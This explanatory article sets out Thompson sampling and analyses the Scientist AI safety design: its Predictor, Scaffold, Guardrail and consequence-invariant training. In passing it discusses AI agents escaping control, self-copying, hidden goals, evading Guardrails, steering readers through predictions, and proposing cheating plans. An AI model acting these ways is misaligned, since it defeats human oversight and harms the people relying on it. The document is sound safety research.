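# Thompson sampling and the claim that Bayesian hypothesis sampling does not optimize

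## What are Thompson sampling and Scientist AI?

Thompson sampling is a statistical method for choosing repeatedly among options when nobody knows at the start which is best. William Thompson invented it with a choice between two medical treatments in mind, and websites now use it to decide which advertisement to show the next visitor. Scientist AI is a design for a safe artificial intelligence that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to AI systems that act in the world on their own. It is meant to explain the world and answer questions about it, and to have no goals.

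Both ideas rest on Bayesian statistics. Both attach probabilities to rival hypotheses, and both involve drawing hypotheses at random according to those probabilities.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose that doctors are testing a new drug and are sure that it cures either 80% of patients or 20% of them. Before treating anyone, they give each hypothesis a probability of one half. These starting probabilities are the prior. Then the first patient recovers. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed result if that hypothesis is true, so it is 0.8 for the "strong drug" hypothesis and 0.2 for the "weak drug" one. Multiplying each prior probability by its likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the posterior, which is 80% for the strong drug and 20% for the weak. This posterior is then the prior for the second patient.

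The doctors can now use the posterior in two ways. They can draw a posterior sample, which is a single hypothesis chosen at random according to its posterior probability. They draw "strong" with probability 0.8 and "weak" with probability 0.2, and for the moment reason as if the drawn hypothesis were true. Or they can average the predictions of both hypotheses, weighted by the posterior, to get the posterior predictive. The probability that the next patient recovers is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

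The doctors should expect a 68% cure rate given that they don't know which drug they have, even though neither hypothesis puts the rate at 68%. Sampled cure rates also average 68% over many draws, but each sample uses the rate from one hypothesis, while the predictive averages over both. Thompson sampling draws a plausible success probability (80% or 20% in the example), not a plausible observation such as "the next patient recovers". *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes confusing the two as a common misconception.

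### Bandits and regret

The standard setting for Thompson sampling is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces several arms. Each pays out at its own average rate, which she does not know, and she sees only the payout of the arm she has just pulled. The payout is the reward. It can be money, a click on an advertisement or a patient's recovery, as long as someone has decided how to score it. In Russo and colleagues' account, the function that turns outcomes into rewards is known from the outset and "represents the agent's preferences". The learner has to find out which actions lead to which outcomes.

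In their example, a learner has three actions to choose from. It has tried the first two a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with two successes. A greedy rule, which always takes the action with the best estimate so far, picks the first action and will probably keep picking it forever. It is sensible to give up on the second action, since after a thousand trials there is almost no chance that it is better than the first. But five trials are too few to judge the third. If many rounds remain, a few more attempts take up little of the remaining time and may show that the third action is the better choice for all later rounds. The learner therefore has to balance exploiting what it knows against exploring what it doesn't, since it usually can't do both in the same round. Experimenting at random now and then is inefficient, because it tries the second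 action as often as the more promising third.

Regret measures how well a learner handles this. It is the reward lost over a number of rounds compared with always taking the best action. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, write θ for the unknown facts about the problem, f_θ(a) for the average reward of action a given those facts, and A_t for the action taken in round t. Over T rounds,

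$$\text{Regret}(T,\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a} f_\theta(a)-f_\theta(A_t)\,\middle|\,\theta\right].$$

Bayesian regret is the average of this quantity over the prior on θ. Suppose the doctors also have an old drug that cures exactly half of all patients, and they give it to everyone. If the new drug is the strong one, they lose 0.3 recoveries per patient, or 30 over a hundred patients. If it is the weak one, they lose nothing. With even odds between the two, their Bayesian regret is 15.

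How regret grows matters more than its total. These doctors never learn, so if the new drug is strong, their regret grows in proportion to the number of patients. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

### Thompson's rule

Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis from the posterior and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It then observes the reward, updates the posterior and repeats.

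Ties aside, the rule chooses each action with probability equal to the posterior probability that the action is best, so some writers call it probability matching. Others call it posterior sampling. The drug example shows why the random draw is useful. Suppose the first patient on the new drug had failed to recover. The posterior probability that the new drug is strong would then be 20%, and the posterior predictive probability that the next patient recovers on it would be 0.32, below the old drug's 0.5. Doctors who went by this average would return to the old drug and never find out if the new one was actually better. Under Thompson sampling, the next patient would still have a 20% chance of receiving the new drug, and further failures would lower that chance.

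Thompson sampling goes back to Thompson (1933), *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*. Thompson, who worked in the pathology department at Yale, was interested in how to plan research. He saw no objection to letting data guide action, "however meagre", when someone has to act before more can be collected. Two years later, Thompson (1935), *On the Theory of Apportionment*, restated the proposal. Let P be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the first treatment is better than the second. Thompson preferred to give the first treatment to a share P of patients and the second to the remaining 1 − P, rather than treat both alike up to some point and then drop one entirely. His reason was that this makes the two possible errors equally likely. The chance of assigning a patient to the first treatment when it is worse is P(1 − P), and so is the chance of the opposite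 mistake. This symmetry does not establish that the rule produces the most recoveries, and theorems about its performance came only some eighty years later.

Thompson tested the method with a machine made from the lid of a cardboard box. He put in one ball bearing for every trial so far and one extra for each treatment, with the second treatment's balls dulled in copper sulphate, and shuffled them into a line. He then applied a counting rule to their order, which selected the next treatment with probability P without anyone having to calculate P. In one test he set the first treatment to fail always and the second to fail half the time. Over four runs of 40 simulated trials, the box assigned the bad treatment 5, 9, 7 and 5 times. Each of those assignments lost half a success on average, so the regret was about 3.3 successes per run, compared with 10 for an even split. These experiments were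 tiny and the contrast between treatments was easy to detect, but they show the behaviour that later theory would explain. Thompson also extended the scheme to more than two treatments, though he admitted that his formula no longer gave the probability that each was the best. The modern procedure, which draws a complete hypothesis and acts on it, still selects each treatment with that probability.

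*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) credits Thompson's 1933 paper with the first statement of the two-armed bandit problem. The mathematician Herbert Robbins posed it again in 1952, apparently unaware of Thompson's work, and the name "two-armed bandit" first appeared in print in 1956. Exact solutions proved very hard to find. Jacko quotes a story from the statistician Peter Whittle that the problem drained Allied analysts during the Second World War. Thompson's rule avoids the exact calculation, but researchers mostly neglected it until experiments around 2010 showed how well it performed. By 2017, its users included Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn and Netflix, according to Russo and colleagues.

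### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues worry about AI agents, which are systems that plan and act to achieve goals. An agent with superhuman abilities and the wrong goals might escape human control, and they argue that nobody yet knows how to give such a system the right goals. Their alternative separates understanding from acting and has two parts.

The first part is a world model, which takes in observations and generates theories that could explain them. The theories consist of logical statements about what causes what. The world model should generate each theory in proportion to its posterior probability. This works as it did for the two drugs, except that the number of hypotheses is enormous. A theory has a higher posterior probability if it makes the observed data likely and if it is short, because the prior falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down.

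The second part is an inference machine, which takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is correct. It is designed to use the posterior predictive, which averages over all the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities, unless the question assumes a particular theory. The reason for averaging is safety. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, and a proposed action is certain to cause harm under one and certain to be harmless under the other. The inference machine should report a 50% chance of harm. A system that arbitrarily settled on one theory could report no danger.

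No computer can list every possible theory and add up the results, so Bengio and colleagues plan to approximate both parts with neural networks. One tool they have in mind is the GFlowNet, or generative flow network, a neural sampler trained to generate objects with probability proportional to a given positive score. Researchers in that field call the score a "reward", which can be confused with the reward in a bandit. For a world model, the score of a theory would be its prior multiplied by its likelihood. This measures the theory's brevity and fit to the data, not whether events turn out well for anybody. As of 2025, researchers had used these samplers only for theories within particular domains, short enough for a network much smaller than those of the leading AI systems, and how far the approach could go was still an open question.

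The designers foresee Scientist AI helping human scientists, helping researchers build more capable AI safely, and checking the actions that other AI systems propose. For the last of these uses, the inference machine would only estimate the probability that an action causes harm, and a guardrail would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set threshold.

### Optimization without a goal?

Scientist AI's world model draws theories from a posterior, and its designers call the system non-agentic. Thompson sampling also draws hypotheses from a posterior, and it is a near-optimal method for making decisions. Russo and Van Roy, whose title includes the word "optimize", report earlier proofs that it is asymptotically optimal for bandits whose independent arms either succeed or fail. This means roughly that no sound method can make regret grow more slowly in the long run. These descriptions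 raise the question of how the same operation can be a safeguard in one system and produce good decisions in the other.

On paper, Scientist AI only reports probabilities, but people ask questions in order to act on the answers. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn the system into an agent, perhaps without meaning to. The user writes a program that repeatedly asks what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and feeds the resulting observations back in. This loop looks much like the one Thompson described, except that it uses questions where his used ball bearings.

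The answer depends on distinguishing optimization from goal-directedness. In the sense that matters for Thompson sampling, optimization means reliably choosing actions that score highly on a given reward, and it is measured by how slowly regret grows. (Training a neural network, including Scientist AI's, also involves optimization, but of the network's internal parameters rather than of actions.) Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. Their example is a chess program, which prefers winning to losing. They argue that a classifier that simply learns to assign accurate probabilities has no such preference, but would acquire one if its builders weighted errors on one class twice as heavily as errors on another.

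A system can be goal-directed without optimizing well, and the reverse is also possible. A chess program that prefers to win is goal-directed even if it plays badly and loses every game. Thompson's box of ball bearings optimizes rather well, but it would be odd to say that the box prefers healthy patients. The preference came from Thompson, who decided which results to record as successes. If he had swapped the labels, the same box would have steered patients towards the worse treatment just as efficiently. It is harder to say whether the box, the labels and the experimenter together count as goal-directed, because that depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

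## What does Scientist AI claim about goals and optimization?

Three claims about Scientist AI need separating:

1. The Predictor, which is the component that estimates probabilities, prefers no outcome in the world to any other.
2. Training never rewards the Predictor for the real-world effects of its predictions.
3. A system that makes decisions by drawing posterior samples does not optimize strongly.

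The designers assert only the first two. The third is an inference a reader might draw from their papers. It is the one that Thompson sampling calls into question, because Thompson's rule makes every decision by drawing a posterior sample.

The name "Predictor" comes from *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, June 2026, revised in July). The Predictor has the same role as the inference machine in the 2025 proposal. Most of the paper's authors work at LawZero, the institute developing Scientist AI.

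### Three pillars of agency

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that agency rests on three pillars, each a matter of degree: affordances, goal-directedness (as defined earlier) and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, compares the affordances of a scale, which can only display a weight, with those of a language model that can access the internet, send emails and run code. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

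In the 2025 account, an AI needs intelligence, goals, and the ability to act in the world to pose a serious risk of escaping human control, so removing any one of these should remove most of the danger. The designers try to remove two for redundancy. Scientist AI should be as intelligent as possible, but it should have no goals and be able only to output probabilities.

Even those outputs leave little room for choice, because a question has exactly one correct posterior probability given a prior and a body of data. A perfectly trained Predictor would output that number regardless of what people then did with it. The exception is a question with an impossible premise. Its probability is zero divided by zero, so training does not constrain the answer, and a hidden agent inside the network could choose one that influences whoever reads it. Bengio and colleagues therefore want the system to reject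 such questions.

The 2025 paper starts from the economist's definition of a rational agent, which has beliefs and preferences and acts to maximize its expected utility. It adds that something that maximizes utility only approximately can still be an agent. By this standard, weakening an optimizer does not make it non-agentic, and the paper does not include strength of optimization among its pillars of agency.

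A system can have goals even if one of its components has none. Bengio and colleagues say that a language model trained only to model the distribution of human text is not goal-directed. But a program can use that model to pursue a goal by putting the goal into the prompt at each step and carrying out whatever the model outputs.

### Training that does not reward outcomes

Bengio and colleagues (2026) require the people who build the Predictor to use consequence-invariant training. Under this rule, nothing rewards, penalizes or selects a Predictor because of what happens once people use its answers, or because of what anyone expects or wants to happen. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and its training loss measures only how far its answers are from the posterior.

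Suppose a Predictor forecasts wheat prices and traders act on its forecasts. The engineers may ask it how its forecast will affect the price. They must not reward it because the price moved, or keep one version of the network over another because markets were calmer after its release. They also must not keep a version because its published forecasts were the most accurate, since a forecast can make itself come true by moving the market. Once the prices are known, the engineers can add them to the dataset for a later training run as ordinary observations.

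The formal version of the rule uses symmetry. Take a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow. Swapping the labels "heads" and "tails" changes nothing about the past and leaves every prior probability as it was. Write σ for any relabelling of possible futures with these two properties, Q for a Predictor, σQ for the same Predictor with the labels swapped, and J for the training loss. The loss is consequence-invariant if

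$$J(\sigma Q)=J(Q)\quad\text{for every such }\sigma.$$

A loss that favoured Predictors whose answers led to heads would fail this test, because swapping the labels would turn a favoured Predictor into a disfavoured one. The rule for updating the network must meet a similar condition. This fits the 2025 definition of goal-directedness, under which a system has a goal if it breaks a symmetry between outcomes that were previously on a par.

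The paper proves that the exact posterior has this symmetry. A real network won't have it exactly, because its errors will be asymmetric, so the paper requires it only of the training. Even a perfectly symmetric Predictor could do some steering. In one example, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and the Predictor's published forecast influences the odds. A symmetric Predictor could not steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 would come with an equal pull towards −5. But it could steer the number towards zero, because swapping left and right leaves zero unchanged. The paper also concedes that consequence-invariant training is difficult to verify from a system's behaviour, and that the relationship between the formal symmetry and the plain-language rule is not fully worked out.

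LawZero makes the same claim in its public statements. Its announcement of the paper describes a Predictor with no incentive to influence future events through its predictions, and its *The Case for Scientist AI* describes one that is never trained to act in the world. *AI Safety*, a September 2026 position paper by Lu and Bengio, concludes that the design removes the Predictor's incentives to manipulate people, conceal information or acquire influence.

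The training rule alone does not establish this conclusion. Not rewarding manipulation removes one reason a network might learn it, but training could still produce a network with goals by accident. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the problem as getting from a safe start to a safe end. A randomly initialized network has no coherent goals, and neither does the ideal posterior that training aims for, but the network could pick up a goal in between.

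### The safety bound

The main theorem of the 2026 paper addresses this danger. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor.

To apply it, the designers first name a harmful event, such as the system copying itself to a server beyond human control. They then compare two policies. Under one, the system releases the Predictor's answers except for those that the Guardrail withholds. Under the other, it never answers anything. A Predictor is dangerous if the first policy raises the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set amount relative to the second. (The log-odds of an event with probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) The theorem states that, at every step of training,

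$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor is dangerous})\;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

If all the networks that random initialization could produce are sorted into narrow bands by training loss, R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous networks within a band. If at most one network in a billion is dangerous in any band before training, and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

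Those numbers are invented, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute the real ones in practice. The proof, a few lines long, assumes that the cap C_bad exists and then averages over the bands. Any reassurance the theorem offers comes from the argument that both numbers are small.

For R_shell, the argument is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example of a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, severe harm to a hundred users might require the Guardrail to misjudge a hundred critical messages to each of them. If each error occurs in 1% of networks, and the errors are independent, the share of networks that make all 10,000 is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. The paper stresses that this is an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This caveat matters because a network with one mistaken belief about what harms vulnerable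 people could make the same error in every conversation, and such networks might be far more common than the calculation suggests.

For C_bad, the argument relies on consequence-invariant training. If training contains no signal about outcomes in the world, it can favour dangerous networks only if being dangerous happens to correlate with something else, such as how well a network fits the data. This is plausible but has not been proved. One proposed test is to search for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

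The wider safety argument needs two more assumptions. The first is that nobody chose the prior or the data to steer what happens after deployment. The second is that the ideal posterior, combined with the Guardrail, stays within the permitted level of harm over a whole deployment. Checking each answer separately does not ensure this, since many small, acceptable risks can add up to a large one. The theorem also measures harm by the posterior's own estimate, so a hazard that the data do not reveal would not count.

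The bound is about the Predictor. It doesn't cover people misusing an honest Predictor, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, interactions between several Predictors, or the safety of any agent built on top of the Predictor.

### The Predictor and the Scaffold

The Scaffold is the code that sends questions to the Predictor and decides what to do with the answers. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, but the Scaffold can keep records, combine answers and call on other AI systems, including untrusted agents. Bengio and colleagues say the whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor is not, and they write in the abstract that their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system".

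The split means that some preferences belong in the Scaffold. The Guardrail, for instance, has to treat harmful and harmless outcomes differently in order to avoid harm. Choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts also requires a preference. Suppose that a bank has a 5% chance of collapse if the Predictor publishes a forecast of 5%, but a 90% chance if it publishes 90%, because depositors panic. Either forecast would be correct if published, so they can't be ranked by accuracy. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing without regard to the consequences, for example by releasing the answer that commits the least about the future. The later paper allows the Scaffold to choose the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm, as long as it follows explicit rules that people have audited.

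The system as a whole can therefore have definite preferences about outcomes even if the Predictor has none. The designers want people to write those preferences down in the Scaffold, where others can inspect them, rather than have them emerge unnoticed in a neural network.

### Reward matching and reward maximization

A comparison in the 2025 paper could suggest that posterior sampling optimizes only weakly. Bengio and colleagues contrast reward maximization, the usual aim of reinforcement learning, with reward matching. A maximizer can settle on any single way of acting that does better than similar alternatives, while a matcher looks for all the ways of getting a high reward. If three plans have rewards of 8, 8 and 4, a maximizer may choose the first plan every time. A matcher that samples plans in proportion to their rewards chooses them with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%.

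Scientist AI uses this comparison to make a point about beliefs. The maximizer is like a learner that settles on one theory, while the matcher is like one that averages over all the plausible theories. The paper claims that averaging gives the protection against overconfidence described earlier. It does not claim that an agent that matched rewards would be harmless, though matching may sound like a milder way to pursue a reward.

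The paper notes that changing a GFlowNet's "temperature" setting, which controls how strongly it favours high scores, can turn the sampler from a matcher into an approximate optimizer. In the example above, sampling in proportion to the tenth power of the reward would cut the worst plan's share from 20% to about 0.05%.

They also admit that when someone asks Scientist AI for a plan of action, sampling high-probability plans "might mimic reward maximization". Their second worry is that a goal that is hard to achieve safely could lead to plans that exploit loopholes in the safety instructions; neither problem requires a formal reward function.

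Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. If someone asks for a plan on the assumption that it succeeds, then

$$P(\text{plan}\mid\text{success})\;\propto\; P(\text{plan})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{plan}).$$

Suppose 99.9% of the plans people would write for some project are honest and 0.1% involve cheating, which always works. If honest plans succeed half the time, only about 0.2% of successful plans involve cheating. But if honest plans succeed once in 10,000 attempts, about 91% of successful plans involve cheating. A sampler that draws from the posterior over successful plans is working as its designers intended, and for a difficult enough goal it will usually propose cheating.

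The claims about the Predictor's goals and training can still be true in this example. The Predictor need not have the goal of making the project succeed, and its training need not have rewarded success. But it does not follow that decisions based on posterior samples must be weakly optimized.

### Three routes from predictions to decisions

The simplest way for the Predictor to affect a decision is through the Guardrail, which can veto actions proposed by another AI or the Scaffold. In the 2025 version, the system considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule and estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of them. The 2026 version is defined for releasing answers, and it compares the log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it stays silent. If releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds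 rise by about 2.3, and a Guardrail with a threshold of 1 withholds the answer. If the probability would rise only to 0.15%, the log-odds rise by about 0.4, and the Guardrail allows the answer.

The danger on this route is that the Guardrail underestimates a risk, perhaps because a clever agent has found its blind spots. Bengio and colleagues propose a stricter threshold where the estimate is uncertain, and require the Guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks. The Guardrail should also reject requests whose premises are contradictory or wildly improbable. The 2026 paper adds that a veto is a safeguard only if doing nothing is safe; otherwise, the system needs a cautious default action. The designers leave open whether any of this would guarantee safety against a powerful agent that hides its goals.

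The 2025 plan also includes a separate neural network, the experiment generator, which proposes scientific experiments for humans to carry out or simulate. It samples experiments with a probability that rises with their information gain, the amount by which the result should reduce uncertainty about the theories. In the earlier drug example, if the two hypotheses are equally likely, treating one more patient has an expected information gain of about 0.28 bits, and one bit would settle the question. Repeating a measurement whose result both theories predict equally well would provide no information gain.

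To train the generator, the designers would draw a candidate experiment, then a relevant theory from the posterior, and then a result that the theory predicts. They would use many of these simulated experiments to train a network to estimate information gain, and use its estimates to train the generator. Posterior samples therefore help determine which experiments a laboratory runs. The score measures information gain rather than money or cured patients, but it still applies to actions in the world, and the generator is more likely to choose actions that score highly.

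The most informative experiment might be dangerous or unethical, so Bengio and colleagues would use Scientist AI as a Guardrail for the generator. They would also rule out experiments that tamper with the source of the information by excluding hacking from the scope of an experiment and treating the AI's own computations as outside the world it reasons about.

Fornasiere and colleagues seem to take a stricter position. They write that Scientist AI has no drive to resolve its uncertainty by intervening in the world, and that users have no way to give it one. This is a reasonable description of the Predictor, but it is hard to reconcile with a system that includes the experiment generator from 2025, which exists to find interventions that resolve uncertainty.

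A Scaffold that asks for plans and executes them is the route with the fewest built-in limits. Bengio and colleagues warned about this loop in 2025, though they also suggested that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails in place, could be a good starting point for designing safer agents. Their safeguards include checking questions and answers with a second copy of Scientist AI and keeping no memory between queries. They would also pose questions about an imaginary world in which the AI's output has no effect, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. These measures make it harder for the Predictor to pursue a hidden plan of its own, but they do less to stop a Scaffold that keeps its own memory and reads the answers in the real world. Fornasiere and colleagues would also restrict access so that members of the public could not ask what an agent, such as an expert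 chemist, would do in their position.

By September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents had broken into real organizations' computer systems during security tests, Lu and Bengio were recommending a design that included an agentic Scaffold. This external Scaffold receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions. The Predictor estimates the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty of each important action, and explicit safety criteria determine whether the action can go ahead. If the Scaffold proposes a software patch, for example, the Predictor could estimate the chance that the patch fixes the fault, interrupts an essential service or opens a new security hole.

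This differs from the loop the 2025 paper warned about, because the Scaffold draws up the plan and the Predictor only assesses it. But Lu and Bengio do not specify how the Scaffold should choose among plans that pass the safety checks. If it chose the plan with the greatest predicted benefit, it would be optimizing, and a more accurate Predictor would help it optimize more effectively. Their safeguards are limits on the Scaffold's tools and permissions, independent checks, monitoring that the agent cannot detect, and human approval for some decisions. The safety bound does not cover this arrangement, and Bengio and colleagues list safety cases for agentic Scaffolds as future work.

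## How does Thompson sampling turn a posterior sample into an action?

Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis from the posterior, then finds the best action under it. These two steps are easiest to tell apart when each arm's reward is either 0 or 1.

### The algorithm for arms that pay 0 or 1

Each arm has an unknown success rate between 0 and 1. Statisticians usually describe beliefs about such a rate with a Beta distribution. Beta(α, β) gives each rate x a density proportional to x<sup>α−1</sup>(1 − x)<sup>β−1</sup>. Its mean is α/(α + β), and it narrows as α + β grows. Beta(1, 1) treats all rates as equally likely.

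If an arm's success rate is x, a success has likelihood x and a failure has likelihood 1 − x. Bayes' rule multiplies the Beta density by this likelihood, which raises the exponent of x or of 1 − x by one. A success therefore adds one to α, and a failure adds one to β.

Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, analyse the algorithm in this form. Every arm starts at Beta(1, 1), and the learner then repeats four steps:

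1. Sample: for each arm, draw one success rate at random from its current Beta distribution.
2. Choose: pull the arm with the largest drawn rate.
3. Observe: record whether the arm paid 1 or 0.
4. Update: add one to that arm's α after a success, or to its β after a failure, and leave the other arms as they were.

Steps 1 and 4 are inference, since they deal only with what is probably true of the arms. Step 2 is the maximization, and it is the only step that depends on a success being better than a failure. Pulling the arm with the smallest drawn rate instead would have the same effect as swapping the labels on Thompson's box.

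Russo and colleagues compare Thompson sampling with a greedy algorithm that has the same maximization step. The two differ only in step 1, where the greedy algorithm uses each arm's mean, α/(α + β), instead of a random draw. In simulations with true payout rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the greedy algorithm could get stuck on the worst arm if that arm paid out on its first two pulls, because its estimate then stayed above the 0.5 of the untried arms. Thompson sampling was choosing the best arm by the thousandth round in the great majority of 10,000 runs.

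### A worked example

Suppose arm 1 has paid out 7 times in 10 pulls and arm 2 once in 2 pulls. With flat priors, the posteriors are Beta(8, 4) for arm 1, with a mean of 0.667, and Beta(2, 2) for arm 2, with a mean of 0.5. A greedy learner would pull arm 1, but a Thompson sampler draws one value from each posterior and pulls arm 2 whenever arm 2's value is larger.

To find out how often that happens, fix arm 1's draw at some value x. The probability that a draw from Beta(2, 2) exceeds x is 1 − 3x² + 2x³. The next step is to average this over arm 1's posterior. Under Beta(8, 4), the average of θ₁² is (8 × 9)/(12 × 13) = 6/13, and the average of θ₁³ is (8 × 9 × 10)/(12 × 13 × 14) = 30/91. Therefore

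$$P(\theta_2>\theta_1)=1-3\cdot\frac{6}{13}+2\cdot\frac{30}{91}=\frac{25}{91}\approx 27.5\%.$$

If the learner draws 0.58 for arm 1 and 0.66 for arm 2, it pulls arm 2. If the pull fails, arm 2's posterior becomes Beta(2, 3), and the same calculation gives arm 2 a 14% chance of selection in the next round. If the pull succeeds, the posterior becomes Beta(3, 2) and the chance rises to 41%.

Pulling arm 1 would have changed the chance of selecting arm 2 less, because the posterior for arm 1 was already fairly narrow. That chance would be 24% after a success on arm 1 and 34% after a failure.

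Now suppose the learner has ten times as much data with the same success fractions, so that arm 1 has 70 successes and 30 failures and arm 2 has 10 of each. The posterior means are 0.696 and 0.5, close to what they were, but the posteriors are much narrower. The standard deviation of the difference between the two draws has fallen from 0.26 to 0.11. Arm 2 now wins only if the difference is more than about 1.7 standard deviations from its mean in arm 2's favor, which happens about 4% of the time by the normal approximation.

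The learner has no schedule for reducing exploration. Arm 2's share fell because the data kept indicating that it was worse, and it would have risen if arm 2 had started to do better.

### Probability matching

The 27.5% in the example is also the posterior probability that arm 2 is the better arm. This is the matching property mentioned earlier, and Russo and Van Roy build their analysis on it.

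Write H<sub>t</sub> for everything the learner has seen before round t, θ for the true facts and θ̂ for the hypothesis the learner draws. Let a*(·) be the function that takes a hypothesis and returns the best action under it, with some fixed rule for ties. The best action is a*(θ), which the learner doesn't know. The action it takes is A<sub>t</sub> = a*(θ̂). Given the history, θ and θ̂ have the same distribution, because the learner drew θ̂ from the posterior and the posterior is the distribution of θ given the history. Applying the same function to both must give results with the same distribution, so for every action a,

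$$P(A_t=a\mid H_t)=P(a^*(\hat\theta)=a\mid H_t)=P(a^*(\theta)=a\mid H_t).$$

The argument requires a draw from the exact posterior, but it also holds for dependent arms and for rewards other than 0 and 1. The probabilities are the learner's own, so a learner with a bad prior will choose actions with probabilities that match bad estimates of how likely each is to be best.

In the earlier three-action example from Russo and colleagues, Thompson sampling chooses the two well-tested actions with probabilities of about 0.82 and 0, and the rarely tried third action with probability 0.18.

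Thompson sampling chooses each arm with the posterior probability that it is best, so it can still choose the wrong one. The sampled hypothesis and the truth are like two independent draws from the same posterior, and they can disagree about which arm is best. If q<sub>i</sub> is the posterior probability that arm i is best, the chance of a mistake in the next round is 1 − Σq<sub>i</sub>². In the two-arm example, this chance is 40%, compared with 27% for a greedy learner, so Thompson sampling is the worse rule if there is only one round to play.

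It can't be worse by more than a factor of two, though. If the leading arm is best with probability q, the greedy learner errs with probability 1 − q. The Thompson sampler errs with probability at most 1 − q², which is (1 + q)(1 − q) and so no more than twice as much. Sellke and Valiant (2026), in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, prove that the factor of two still holds over any fixed number of rounds, and against every possible policy, including one that plans ahead perfectly to make as few mistakes as it can. This confirms a conjecture from 2014. (They credit the proof to an early version of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model.)

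The theorem applies only when the arms are independent under the prior and change only when the learner pulls them. It also counts every wrong choice equally, however little reward the learner loses, so it gives a different kind of guarantee from the theorems about regret.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Probability matching differs from choosing actions in proportion to their estimated rewards, as the reward matcher in Bengio and colleagues' comparison does. The two are easy to confuse because both are random and favour the arm that looks better. In the two-arm example, reward-proportional sampling would choose arm 2 with probability 0.5/(0.667 + 0.5), or about 43%. With ten times the data, that probability would be 0.5/(0.696 + 0.5), or about 42%.

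| Arm 1: successes, failures | Arm 2: successes, failures | Thompson sampling picks arm 2 | Reward-proportional sampling picks arm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 3 | 1, 1 | 27.5% | 43% |
| 70, 30 | 10, 10 | about 4% | 42% |
| 700, 300 | 100, 100 | less than one time in a million | 42% |

The randomness in Thompson sampling comes from uncertainty about which arm is better, so it fades as evidence accumulates. Reward-proportional sampling would stay random even if the learner knew both rates exactly. With true rates of 0.7 and 0.5, it would keep pulling the worse arm in five rounds out of twelve, and its regret would grow linearly, by about 83 successes per thousand rounds.

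It also wastes pulls on arms that the data have already ruled out. In the three-action example, it would give 28% of the pulls to the second action and 30% to the little-tried third.

Adding a constant to every payout also changes how often reward-proportional sampling chooses each arm. If the constant were 10, the two arms would have estimated rewards of 10.667 and 10.5, and reward-proportional sampling would choose between them almost evenly. Thompson sampling would behave as before, because the constant doesn't change which arm has the larger drawn value.

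Whether the procedure optimizes therefore depends on where the proportional sampling takes place. Scientist AI's world model samples theories in step 1. If step 2 then picks the best action under the sampled theory, the result is Thompson sampling, with all its optimizing power. Only a system that samples actions in proportion to reward leaves out the maximization.

### Why one sample, and why a new one each round

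Thompson sampling explores because it acts on a single draw from the posterior. If the learner instead drew several rates for each arm and pulled the arm with the higher average, the more draws it averaged, the less it would explore. With ten draws per arm in the two-arm example, arm 2's share would fall from 27.5% to about 2%, although the learner would know no more about arm 2 than before. With a hundred draws per arm, the learner would almost never choose arm 2, and the rule would be practically the same as the greedy one.

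A single draw from each arm's posterior works because the posterior's spread reflects how much the learner still doesn't know about that arm. An arm with a wide posterior sometimes gets a very high draw, and then the learner tries it. An arm that is almost certainly bad hardly ever gets a draw high enough to be chosen.

Thompson sampling differs from the main alternative, upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms, which give each arm the highest rate that is still plausible. UCB estimates are therefore optimistic, especially for arms with little data. As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, a Thompson sample is not an optimistic estimate. Once an arm's posterior has narrowed around its true rate, about half of the draws fall below that rate. The usual proofs for UCB algorithms rely on the best arm's estimate rarely being too low, so they do not carry over to Thompson sampling.

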